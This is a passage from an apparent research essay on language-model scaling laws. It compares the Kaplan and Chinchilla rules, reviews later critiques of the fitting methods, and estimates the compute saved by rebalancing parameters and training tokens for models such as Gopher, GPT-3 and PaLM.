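Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, which is similar to subtracting a fixed number from every model's parameter count. When Schaeffer and colleagues shifted the counts by fixed numbers between about minus and plus 40 million, nearly the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With β unchanged, the exponent for model size would fall from about 0.65 to 0.43 across that range. The rule can therefore fail, but only if the errors are much larger than the discrepancy in the paper. These tests cover only counting errors, so new experiments are needed to find out whether the rule holds for other models and other text.

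Besiroglu and colleagues note that Google, in its work on PaLM 2, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek both found that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate.

### Newer problems with the fitting

Work in 2026 has focused on how researchers choose their training runs and fit curves to them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) examines experiments in which every model has the same ratio of tokens to parameters. If D is always 20N and the exponents α and β are nearly equal, the size and data terms shrink at nearly the same rate as the models grow, so researchers can estimate the sum of the two terms but not how much each contributes. A developer who trains every model at 20 tokens per parameter therefore gathers almost no evidence about whether 20 is the best ratio.

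Kricheli and colleagues derived a test for whether a set of runs covers enough different ratios, and 13 of the 24 published designs they checked failed it. The Chinchilla experiments passed comfortably, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. In Kricheli and colleagues' own experiments with models of 5 million to 77 million parameters, sets of runs with more varied ratios predicted the loss of other models better in 97% of comparisons.

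The method of fixed budgets has a different weakness. Researchers have to choose which model sizes to train by guessing where the lowest loss will be. Czech and colleagues show that if the guess drifts away from the true minimum as budgets grow, the fitted exponent is wrong. They compared this method, which fits parabolas to the losses, with a direct fit of the loss formula on the recovered Chinchilla data. At Chinchilla's budget, the parabolas gave a split between model size and data that wasted 38% of the compute, judged by the direct fit. Removing badly placed runs and other poor data cut this to 12.5%.

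The formula itself may also be too simple. It adds a size term to a data term, so extra text is supposed to help a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on 404 published runs, known as the Farseer data, and 134 of their own. In both sets, extra text lowered the loss more in larger models. They added one exponent, k, to the formula:

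L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

When k = 1, the new formula is the same as the Chinchilla formula. Fits to the two main datasets gave k between 0.31 and 0.45. The new formula cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the Farseer data. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the new formula did no better than the old one. The 2022 analysis therefore largely holds for its own data, but it is less safe to apply its constants to other models.

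### What the number 20 depends on

Many later models have had far more than 20 tokens per parameter, often because developers deliberately overtrained them to make them cheaper to run. Their ratios therefore don't show that the compute-optimal ratio has moved. Only experiments that compare different model sizes and amounts of text can locate the optimum. Czech and colleagues observe that developers usually overtrain small and medium-sized commercial models deliberately, while the largest models in a family are often still close to compute-optimal.

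Even the optimum is not a universal constant. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the size and data exponents are both one third, which fits the Chinchilla data well. The loss above its floor is then c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3), where c_N and c_D are coefficients. For a fixed product of N and D, this sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, so the best ratio is

D/N = (c_D/c_N)^3.

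Compute drops out, so the best ratio stays constant as budgets grow. But its value depends on the cube of the two coefficients' ratio, so small changes in the text or the network can shift it noticeably. If better text lowered c_D by 10%, the best ratio would fall by 27%, from 20 tokens per parameter to under 15.

They are also hard to measure, because the loss changes little near its minimum. Training at 40 tokens per parameter when 20 is best wastes only about 4% of the compute, according to Besiroglu's corrected constants.

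DeepSeek found that cleaner text favours larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. On OpenWebText2, which it considered high in quality, its exponent for model size was 0.578. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection. They suspect the difference came from repeated data, because OpenWebText2 holds only about 30 billion tokens and DeepSeek probably trained on some of it more than once. Hu and colleagues, who developed the small MiniCPM models, reported a shift towards more tokens per parameter and credited better model designs. But Porian's models had most of the same improvements and stayed close to the Chinchilla rule. Hu's experiments also covered only 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and are among those that fail Kricheli's test. Data quality plausibly affects the best ratio, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

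The rule of 20 tokens per parameter assumes that no training text is repeated. Porian and colleagues cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues that found only a marginal loss from up to four passes over the same data, so moderate repetition should not change the rule much. Heavier repetition needs a different formula, with separate terms for new and repeated text.

When a tokenizer packs more text into each token, 20 tokens per parameter amounts to more training text. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) therefore measures training text in bytes and treats the number of bytes per token as a separate variable.

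Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By the 6ND formula, it was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. Meta had estimated from fixed-budget experiments that the best number of tokens grows as C^0.537, where C is compute, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters would rise by about 19% with each tenfold increase in compute. Starting from 20 at Chinchilla's budget, the ratio would reach only about 27 at Llama 3's, so Meta's curve must also have been above 20 at Chinchilla's budget.

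Czech and colleagues recovered the Llama 3 data from the published chart and fitted the loss formula directly. They concluded that the parabolas had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. If Meta's estimate was close to the model it trained, the same data would support roughly 650 billion parameters and 9.8 trillion tokens, or 15 tokens per parameter. Much of the apparent rise in the best ratio may therefore come from the fitting method. The error wasted a relatively small share of the training budget, 6.5%. Videau and colleagues found that the direction of the trend depends on the dataset. The best ratio fell with compute on the Farseer data, while the fit to Meta's own runs implied a rise.

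Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, would have 10 tokens per parameter after training on 1 trillion tokens, but 100 per active parameter. A ratio for such a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parameters it counts. N in the 6ND formula should be the active count, because that determines the compute. The best ratio may also change differently as compute grows. Czech and colleagues cite a mixture-of-experts model for text and images in which β is 1.91 times α. The best model size would then grow as C^0.66, and the best ratio would halve with each tenfold increase in compute. That model differs from Chinchilla in both data and design, so the result does not show which is responsible.

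## How much compute did the correction save?

Published estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from the Chinchilla rule range from a factor of 1.75 to nearly 10. They are based on different assumptions about the compute budget, the constants in the loss formula and what developers would have done without the correction. For the large models that laboratories had trained by early 2022, the best-supported estimate is a factor of about two.

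### The published estimates

Ho and colleagues estimated the gain in an appendix to their study of algorithmic progress. They used a separate loss function for the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules, and found the best split between model size and training data under each for a range of compute budgets. For every budget, they then calculated how much compute the Chinchilla rule would need to match the Kaplan rule's loss. The gain is the original budget divided by this smaller one. It was 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and 4 at the scale of PaLM.

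The researchers stopped at PaLM because Google had probably trained it before the new scaling laws were available. GPT-4 was larger, but they thought OpenAI was unlikely to have trained it without a better understanding of scaling. A gain calculated at GPT-4's scale would therefore measure the compute saved relative to a training run that probably would never have happened.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025; since revised) treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss and the new method needs C/f(C), the gain at that budget is f(C). The paper assumes that the Chinchilla loss formula is true and uses it to predict the loss of a model whose size and amount of training text follow the Kaplan rule. Because the same formula gives the loss for both methods, the estimated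 gain comes only from how they split compute between parameters and tokens.

### A closed form for the gain

Gundlach and colleagues use the Chinchilla loss formula with the constants printed in the paper, where the floor is 1.69 and the exponents are 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. If a developer always chooses the best split, the reducible loss is a simple power of compute. It falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β), or 0.154 with these constants. Turning the relation round gives the least compute that can reach a given loss L:

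C_best(L) = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5.

The exponent 6.5, which is 1/γ, makes the gain very sensitive to small differences in loss. A model with 1% more reducible loss than necessary could have reached the same loss with about 6% less compute.

The next step is the split that the Kaplan rule recommends. From a chart in Kaplan's paper, after converting the units, Gundlach and colleagues obtain

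N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27.

Putting these into the loss formula turns the size term into 28,737.9/C^0.2482 and the data term into 20.337/C^0.0756. The exponents are products, 0.34 × 0.73 and 0.28 × 0.27. The gain M(C) is the budget C divided by the least compute that reaches the same loss:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 × C × (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512.

The gain is 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and 9.4 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the compute frontier of 2025. They describe the gain at that frontier as nearly 10.

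As the compute budget grows, the gain first falls and then rises. At 10^16 FLOP, the formula gives a gain of 2.6, because the Kaplan rule gives a model that is too small at such low budgets. The two rules give the same model size at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, where the gain is 1. By 10^21 FLOP, the gain has reached only 1.8.

Part of that gap at the low end arises because Kaplan's team left embeddings out of its parameter counts. At 10^16 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives 1.7 million non-embedding parameters. Under Pearce and Song's fitted relation, that model has about 7.4 million parameters in total, not far from the 10 million that the printed constants give.

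Gundlach and colleagues also offer a shortcut for budgets of roughly 10^23 FLOP and above:

M(C) ≈ 6.13 × 10^−12 × C^0.508.

The shortcut leaves out the size term, which becomes negligible in a very large model. At GPT-3's budget of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, however, the size term is still 11% of the reducible loss, and raising the sum to the power 6.5 magnifies the error from omitting it. The full formula gives a gain of 11.2 and the shortcut only 5.3, so the full formula is the right one for any model of that period.

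### Gopher as a worked example

The same method works for a real model, using the parameter and token counts that the developer chose instead of the split that a rule recommends. The results below are new calculations from the published constants and do not appear in any source.

Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens give a training compute of 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered after finding the fitting error, its reducible loss is

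482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.050 + 0.132 = 0.182.

The lowest reducible loss R that any split can reach with compute C follows from the formulas for the best N and D:

R(C) = 1,968 × (C/6)^(−0.1783).

Setting R to Gopher's 0.1824 and solving for C gives

C = 6 × (1,968/0.1824)^5.609 = 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

DeepMind used 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP to train Gopher, 2.0 times the compute needed to match its performance. The smaller compute budget would train a model with 47 billion parameters on about 890 billion tokens, or 19 per parameter.

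With the full budget and the best split between model size and training data, the reducible loss would have been 0.161 instead of 0.182. This would have lowered the total loss, which includes the part that no model can remove, by only about 1%, but at this scale a 1% reduction takes twice the compute.

The constants printed in the Chinchilla paper give a different answer, a 3.9-fold gain. With these constants, Gopher's reducible loss is 0.303, of which 0.251 comes from the shortage of text, and the least compute needed to reach that loss is 1.28 × 10^23 FLOP. But the model that matches Gopher at this compute would have just 16 billion parameters and train on 1.3 trillion tokens. That is about 80 tokens per parameter, four times the ratio in the Chinchilla rule.

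Some of the difference comes from rounding. With the unrounded constants from the paper's source file, the gain for Gopher falls from 3.9 to 3.1. Correcting the fit then lowers it to 2.0, mainly because the corrected data term is much smaller at 300 billion tokens. The shortage of text did less harm than the original fit implied, so fixing the shortage saved less compute.

### The same calculation for other models

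The table shows the same calculation for three other large models and for Chinchilla. These figures are also new calculations, not published estimates. The PaLM calculation uses 1.44 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Ho and colleagues list.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | Gain, printed constants | Gain, same constants before rounding | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
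| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| MT-NLG 530B | 8.6 × 10^23 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10^23 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The last row is a useful check on the constants. The corrected ones imply that Chinchilla already had the best balance of model size and training text for its compute, whereas the printed ones imply that DeepMind could have saved a sixth of that compute by training an even smaller model on even more text.

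Ho and colleagues' estimate of 4 for PaLM's scale is close to the 3.6 in the column for the printed constants and far from the 1.7 in the last column. Their appendix does not list the constants, but they probably used the printed ones. Gundlach and colleagues state that they used the printed constants. Replacing those with the corrected constants, while keeping the same version of the Kaplan rule, lowers the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP from 3.7 to 2.4.

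The table also shows that the gain depends much more on the ratio of tokens to parameters than on compute. PaLM took five times as much compute as Gopher but has a smaller gain, because Google trained it on more tokens per parameter. MT-NLG, which has the lowest ratio, has the largest gain.

### Why such a lopsided split cost only a factor of two

Gopher had about one-nineteenth as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, but correcting this saves only half the compute. A simplified version of the loss formula shows why.

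The corrected exponents for size and data, 0.348 and 0.366, are close to each other and not far from one third. Suppose both are exactly one third and the best ratio is 20. The size term and the data term are then equal at the best split. Now let a developer keep the compute fixed but choose a lower ratio, r. The model becomes larger by the square root of 20/r, and its training text becomes smaller by the same factor. With exponents of one third, the data term grows by a factor

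q = (20/r)^(1/6)

and the size term shrinks by the same factor. The reducible loss is therefore (q + 1/q)/2 times its lowest value. Under these assumptions it falls as the sixth root of compute, so the gain is

gain = [(q + 1/q)/2]^6.

For Gopher, 20/r is 18.7 and q is 1.63, so the data term is 63% above its best value. The size term is 39% below, which offsets much of that increase. The reducible loss is therefore 12% too high, and the gain is 2.0. For GPT-3, PaLM and MT-NLG, the simplified formula gives gains of 1.6, 1.7 and 2.9, which match those from the corrected constants to one decimal place.

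The waste grows slowly as the number of tokens per parameter falls below the best ratio. A model trained on 10 tokens per parameter wastes about 4% of its compute, and one trained on 5 wastes about 15%. Switching to the best ratio would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 at 2 tokens per parameter, 2.1 at 1 token and 2.9 at half a token. Developers could therefore be far from the best ratio without wasting half their compute, which may help explain why nobody noticed sooner.

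### The choice of baseline

Any estimate of the saving depends on what developers would have done without the correction. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed the Kaplan rule exactly. At GPT-3's budget, their version of the rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per parameter. Nobody trained such a model, and GPT-3 itself had about a third as many parameters and was trained on three times as much text.

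Other readings of the Kaplan rule are less extreme. For 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues took 4.68 billion parameters as the best size from Kaplan's paper, while Gundlach's equation gives 7.7 billion. Extending the smaller figure to GPT-3's budget gives about 310 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens. The two readings are near the ends of the range that Kaplan's constants allow for different batch sizes.

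The next table shows, again by new calculation, how much this choice matters when the budget is the same in every row.

| Old practice at GPT-3's budget | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Gain, printed constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule, Gundlach's version | 512 | 102 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Kaplan rule, extended from Hoffmann's figure | 311 | 168 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
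| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 | 300 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The estimate falls by a factor of about seven from the top left to the bottom right, for the same budget and discovery. The constants account for a factor of about 2 and the baseline for about 3.5.

Ho and colleagues evidently used a milder version of the Kaplan rule than Gundlach's. They describe GPT-3's 1.7 and PaLM's 1.44 tokens per parameter as close to what the rule recommends, and conclude that developers were following it. At PaLM's budget, however, Gundlach's version would have called for 2.3 trillion parameters and 180 billion tokens, a model Google chose not to build, and the gain over that model would be 26-fold. Ho's fourfold gain at the same scale is relative to something close to the model Google trained. The two published estimates therefore agree less than their overlapping ranges suggest.

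The strict Kaplan rule is still a reasonable baseline for measuring how far the new theory improved on the old one, and for showing that the error would have grown with every increase in compute. The models that laboratories actually trained are the better baseline for estimating how much compute those laboratories were wasting.

The calculations so far estimate how little compute the new rule needs to match an old model. The comparison can also be reversed, to estimate how much compute the old practice would need to match a well-balanced model. If DeepMind had kept Gopher's ratio of about one token per parameter and enlarged both the model and its training text, it would have needed 2.0 times Gopher's compute to reach the loss that the best split gives at Gopher's budget. This agrees with the saving calculated in the first direction.

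But most developers kept training on about 300 billion tokens while enlarging the model, rather than keeping a ratio between the two. With the corrected constants, DeepMind would have needed 1.4 trillion parameters and 4.9 times Gopher's compute to reach the same loss this way. With the printed constants, it could never have reached that loss, because the data term at 300 billion tokens is already higher than the whole reducible loss of the well-balanced model. When the old method levels off like this, the gain over it has no finite value, a possibility Gundlach and colleagues mention in general terms.

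### How much direct evidence there is

All these figures rest on a fitted formula. Nobody on the Chinchilla team trained a half-price model to see whether it would match Gopher.

The Chinchilla paper's controlled comparison of two models at 10^21 FLOP confirms the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size. The smaller model's advantage should have been equivalent to about 10% more compute with the corrected constants, or about 25% with the printed ones. A test this small cannot confirm a twofold saving at a budget 500 times larger.

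Comparing Gopher and Chinchilla directly gives a rougher check. On WikiText-103, a test set of Wikipedia articles, Hoffmann and colleagues report a perplexity of 7.75 for Gopher and 7.16 for Chinchilla. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so Chinchilla's loss is 0.079 lower. The corrected formula predicts a difference of only 0.026, and the original formula with unrounded constants predicts 0.046.

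At face value, the WikiText comparison would favour a larger gain, but it is weak evidence. The formula describes loss on DeepMind's own mixture of training text, while WikiText is a narrow sample of a different kind of text. Test text that leaked into the training data and a better optimiser may also have lowered Chinchilla's loss, and neither effect comes from the new split of compute between model size and training data.

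### What the measure leaves out

A compute-equivalent gain compares models by their loss, while users care about what a model can do. Chinchilla's predicted total loss is 1% to 3% lower than Gopher's, depending on the constants used. Yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on the MMLU exam questions, a bigger difference than the loss alone would suggest.

Using test scores to estimate the compute saved is no easier. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, 16 points below Gopher, although Gopher was trained with only 1.6 times as much compute. By the corrected formula, the difference in loss between these two models is about a third of the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Most of the gap in their scores must therefore have another cause, such as the choice of training text. A gain measured on MMLU would combine the effect of how compute was split between model size and training data with the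 effects of all other differences between the models.

The measure also leaves out the compute needed to use the model after training. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so Gopher needs 560 billion operations per token and Chinchilla 140 billion, a quarter as many. Chinchilla also needs about a quarter of the memory. Hoffmann and colleagues stress these savings, which extend to fine-tuning, or adapting the model to a particular task by further training. A developer who preferred to save compute on training, and built the 47-billion-parameter model that matches Gopher, would need about a sixth of Gopher's operations per token.

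The measured gain leaves out some disadvantages of the new rule. The model that matches Gopher with half the compute needs three times as much text, and the gain doesn't account for the work of collecting it. This mattered little for DeepMind, which had already collected more text than it used, but a developer without such a collection would have had to build one.

Chinchilla's training also took more consecutive steps than Gopher's. DeepMind halved the batch size and used more than four times as many tokens, which means roughly nine times as many updates if both runs doubled their batch size at the halfway point. Each update needed an eighth as much computation, which makes it harder to spread the run over many chips. Two runs with equal compute can therefore take different amounts of time, and a count of operations does not show this difference.

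### A defensible range

A gain of a factor of 1.5 to 3 is defensible for the models of 2020 to early 2022, and 2 is the best single figure for Gopher. The corrected constants give 1.6 to 2.9 for the four models in the table. These constants deserve more weight than the printed ones, which came from a fit that stopped too early.

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the best ratio of tokens to parameters. In the simplified formula, a best ratio of 10 would lower Gopher's gain to 1.5, and a best ratio of 40 would raise it to 2.8. A ratio of 15, near the middle of what Porian and colleagues measured on one collection of web text, gives 1.8. Moderate errors in the Chinchilla rule therefore do not change the estimated gain much.

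Ho and colleagues' figure of 4 is best read as an upper estimate for a real model, because it probably depends on constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. Gains of 10 or more apply only to hypothetical models that follow one strict reading of the Kaplan rule, and the corrected constants halve even those gains.

The correction could have saved more if it had come later. Microsoft and NVIDIA's MT-NLG already had too many parameters for its training text, by a wider margin than OpenAI's or DeepMind's models, and the correction would have been worth almost a threefold increase in its compute. If compute had grown another tenfold and all of the increase had gone to parameters, with the text still at 270 billion tokens, the ratio of tokens to parameters would have fallen to 0.05 and the correction would have been worth more than a tenfold increase in compute.

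## Why could only new training runs benefit, and only once?

When Hoffmann and colleagues published their result in March 2022, the models they criticised already existed. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, was about four times too large for the compute used to train it. Some methods can enlarge a trained model, but the models of 2022 needed to be smaller. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) describes distillation, a common way to get a small model from a large one, in which the developer trains the small model to match the large one. Distillation is itself a new training run, with its own choice of parameters and tokens.

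The length of a run is also hard to change later, because the learning-rate schedule has to match it. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers need to choose both the model's size and the length of the run before training begins.

### Training the old model on more text

The old models had seen too little text, so a laboratory could have trained them on more. The Chinchilla loss formula gives an estimate of the compute this would have required. The figures below are new calculations from the published constants, and they assume text the models had not seen and a learning rate suited to the whole longer run.

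With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.1567, of which 0.0815 comes from its limited size and 0.0752 from its limited text. Gopher's size term is only 0.0503, because the model is four times larger. Gopher could therefore match Chinchilla with a data term of 0.1064. Solving

2,085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.1064

gives D = 542 billion tokens. DeepMind had already trained Gopher on 300 billion, so it would have needed about 240 billion more, at a cost of 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The constants printed in the Chinchilla paper raise this to about 450 billion tokens and 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same constants before rounding give 390 billion tokens and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

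The table extends the calculation to two other models. Their figures are rougher because the developers used different text and tokenizers. For comparison, training Chinchilla from scratch took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Model | Extra tokens, printed constants (billions) | Extra compute, printed constants (FLOP) | Extra tokens, corrected constants (billions) | Extra compute, corrected constants (FLOP) | Running cost per token, relative to Chinchilla |
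|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 590 | 6.1 × 10^23 | 390 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2.5 |
| Gopher | 450 | 7.5 × 10^23 | 240 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 4.0 |
| MT-NLG 530B | 350 | 11 × 10^23 | 150 | 4.9 × 10^23 | 7.6 |

Under the printed constants, a new run takes less compute than further training for all three models. Under the corrected constants, which fit the data better, further training takes less compute for all three. DeepMind could have brought Gopher to Chinchilla's loss with about 30% less compute than it spent on Chinchilla. The old models could therefore still have been improved, since the compute already spent on them reduced the amount still needed, and their size was an advantage once they had more text.

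Further training would still have left Gopher with too few tokens for its size. The extended model would have had 1.9 tokens per parameter and used 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total, about one and a half times what a well-balanced model needs to reach the same loss. Bringing it up to 20 tokens per parameter would have taken another 5.3 trillion tokens and 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train Chinchilla 15 times.

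Gopher would also still have needed four times as much compute per token to run as Chinchilla. Even with the corrected constants, extending Gopher's training would save 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the extra compute needed to run it would cancel that saving after about 430 billion tokens of use. A developer that expects heavier use than that would use less compute overall with the smaller model.

Some laboratories would also have run short of text, though DeepMind had more than it needed. OpenAI had assembled about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, but the model would have needed roughly 690 to 890 billion in total to match Chinchilla.

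### A learning rate that has already fallen

The calculation assumes that DeepMind had planned the longer run from the start. But Gopher's learning rate had peaked at 4 × 10^−5 and fallen about tenfold by the end of training. DeepMind could have continued at this low rate, at which each update changes the parameters very little, or raised it again and risked damaging what the model had learned.

*Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) argues for raising the learning rate again when training continues. If each new stage lowers the rate further, it eventually becomes too small for the model to learn efficiently. The study tested ways of raising it, called re-warming, on a model with 410 million parameters.

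In 2024, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues reported larger experiments in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They trained models on one large collection of text and then continued on another, using more than 200 billion new tokens. They raised the learning rate, lowered it again, and mixed some of the old text into the new. For mostly English collections, 5% old text was enough, but they used 25% when the new text was German. The resulting models performed about as well on average as models of the same size trained from scratch on both collections. This held at 405 million parameters for both kinds of new text, and at 10 billion parameters for the English text.

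That result supports the calculation for Gopher, because it suggests that stopping and restarting need not waste much compute. Ibrahim and colleagues expect larger models to forget less, and cite earlier work that suggests this, but the largest model they tested was 28 times smaller than Gopher.

*Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) gives the opposite advice. Its experiments took a model already trained on 8 trillion tokens and trained it on another 300 billion. Three of the schedules tested raised the learning rate, one of them to only 1.5 times its final value. All three led to lower test scores than letting the rate keep falling from where it had stopped.

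The two studies may disagree because they extended training by very different amounts. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* added less than 4% to the original training text. Gopher would have needed 80% to 150% more text, which is closer to what Ibrahim and colleagues studied. For an extension that long, raising the learning rate would probably have been better, although nobody has compared the two approaches on a model like Gopher.

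Developers can avoid the problem by planning for it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose schedules that hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end, so that training can resume from a point before the final drop. They describe how the Chinese developer DeepSeek did something similar with its DeepSeek-V2 model. DeepSeek resumed from a copy saved before the rate had fallen and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens, 30% of them from the old text. It did this to improve the model's programming, not to correct its ratio of tokens to parameters.

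### What developers did with trained models

One team did change a run already under way. *BLOOM* (2022) describes how BigScience, a research collaboration, was training a model of 176 billion parameters when Hoffmann and colleagues published their scaling laws. BigScience had about 341 billion tokens and had planned to use each of them once. In response to the new results, it trained the model on another 25 billion repeated tokens. The learning rate did not prevent this, because BigScience had set its schedule for up to 410 billion tokens and the rate was still falling.

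The extension raised the ratio from 1.9 to 2.1 tokens per parameter. It lowered the loss by about 0.003, according to the corrected constants and counting the repeated text as new. If BigScience had put the same total compute into a new model with 59 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, the loss would have fallen by about 0.016. These are rough estimates, because the constants come from DeepMind's text, while BLOOM's text covers 46 human languages. The new model would also have needed three times as much text as BigScience had.

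In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) continued training Google's PaLM with a mixture of tasks that included filling in missing stretches of text as well as predicting what comes next. The extra training used only 1.3 billion tokens, added 0.16% to the compute, and took about five days on 512 chips. The new model, U-PaLM, started from a partly trained copy of PaLM and matched the finished PaLM's average score on 26 language tasks with about half the compute.

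U-PaLM's gain on those tasks was about as large as the gain from the Chinchilla rule, and it took a tiny fraction of the compute of a new run. The evidence is limited, since Tay and colleagues could test only three starting points for the largest model. They also had to compare test scores instead of losses, because losses from different training tasks aren't comparable. But U-PaLM shows that developers can apply some improved training methods to a model they have already trained. A better split between parameters and training text is not one of these improvements, and U-PaLM still had about 1.4 tokens per parameter.

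Google had also trained a smaller PaLM model, with 62 billion parameters, for longer on repeated text. Tay and colleagues report that this helped slightly, but less than fresh text did.

Other teams continued training to teach a model something new. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) found only about 150 million tokens of Traditional Chinese in BLOOM's training text. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough for a model of about 8 million parameters. The project added more Traditional Chinese text and used the rule only to show how little there had been.

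### Why the optimum is flat

A developer got the full gain by training a new model with the right split of compute between model size and training data. It could not get the same gain again on the next model, because small changes near the best split make almost no difference in either direction.

At the optimum, the benefit of a slightly larger model exactly offsets the harm of slightly less text. Suppose the developer keeps the compute fixed and builds a model e^x times the best size. Expanding the loss formula around the optimum gives

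reducible loss ≈ lowest reducible loss × (1 + αβx²/2).

There is no term in x, because the two effects cancel. Only the square remains, and the square of a small number is very small. Since the lowest reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α + β)), where C is training compute, the share of extra compute needed to make up for a wrong size is approximately

(α + β)x²/2,

or 0.36x² with the corrected constants. A model 10% larger than the best size therefore needs only about 0.3% more compute to reach the same loss. At one and a half times the best size, the figure is 6%. For an error as large as Gopher's, the approximation is too low and the full formula is necessary.

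The savings shrink as a developer approaches the best ratio in steps. Under the simplified formula with exponents of one third, going from 1.25 to 2.5 tokens per parameter reduces the compute needed for a given loss by 23%. The next two doublings save 18% and 11%, and the last, from 10 to 20, saves only 4%.

Correcting errors in the Chinchilla rule would therefore save little compute. If the best ratio for some collection of text is 15 tokens per parameter instead of 20, a developer who switches saves less than 1%. Meta's estimate for its Llama 3 models implied that the best ratio rises by about 19% with every tenfold increase in compute. If this is right, a developer who started at the best ratio and kept it fixed while increasing compute a thousandfold would waste only about 2%.

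Better text changes the data term and a better network changes the size term, so either may shift the best ratio of data to model size. Both also lower the loss directly, and developers can keep finding such improvements. But readjusting the ratio adds little as long as the developer starts close to the old optimum. For a second correction to be worth a factor of two, developers would again have to be using a ratio nearly twenty times too low or too high.

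In December 2024, Erdil called this shift a "one-time effect", but he was writing about model size, not the compute saved. He estimated that leading models had become about ten times smaller than GPT-4 and listed the change of scaling rule as one of several causes. Because the change could happen only once, he saw no reason for it to keep making models smaller.

The Chinchilla rule supports his reasoning. It lowered the best model size for a given compute budget once, but the best size still grows with compute, and at about 17 times Gopher's budget it reaches Gopher's size again. The compute savings also came only once. Loss changes little with model size near the optimum, so adjusting the size further would save almost no compute.

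### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues appear to contradict this. In their formula, the gain from replacing the Kaplan rule with the Chinchilla rule keeps rising with the compute budget, so a model trained in 2025 seems to benefit much more than one trained in 2022. If the gain is still growing, it is not obvious why it should be called a one-time gain.

The gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule grows with compute because the Kaplan rule increases training text so slowly that the data term comes to dominate the loss. By the published constants, ten times the compute then lowers the reducible loss by about 16%, compared with 30% under the Chinchilla rule. A developer who still follows the Kaplan rule therefore falls further behind with each increase in compute, even though the Chinchilla rule has not changed.

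The next table shows how much the gain from switching to the best split depends on the comparison method. Its figures are new calculations using the corrected constants.

| Old method | Gain at GPT-3's compute | Gain at ten times that compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule, Gundlach's version | 5.5 | 11 |
| 300 billion tokens for every model | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter | 1.6 | 1.6 |
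| Chinchilla rule | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first two methods add too little text as compute grows, so the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule keeps increasing. A developer who kept GPT-3's ratio of training text to model size would waste about the same share of compute at any scale, because the size and data exponents are nearly equal. A developer who already follows the Chinchilla rule gains nothing more from it at any budget.

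A researcher who measures every new model against the Kaplan rule can count the same discovery several times. Suppose a laboratory adopts the Chinchilla rule and then increases its compute tenfold without changing its method. Its gain over the Kaplan rule doubles from 5.5 to 11, as if a second discovery had halved the compute needed for training, even though its method is no better than the one it used for its previous model.

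Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could distort the history of the field. When researchers compare new models with a method that predates a large improvement, the advantage over the old method grows with compute, and they may mistake that growth for a steady flow of further discoveries. Much of that apparent progress would not have appeared without the increase in compute.

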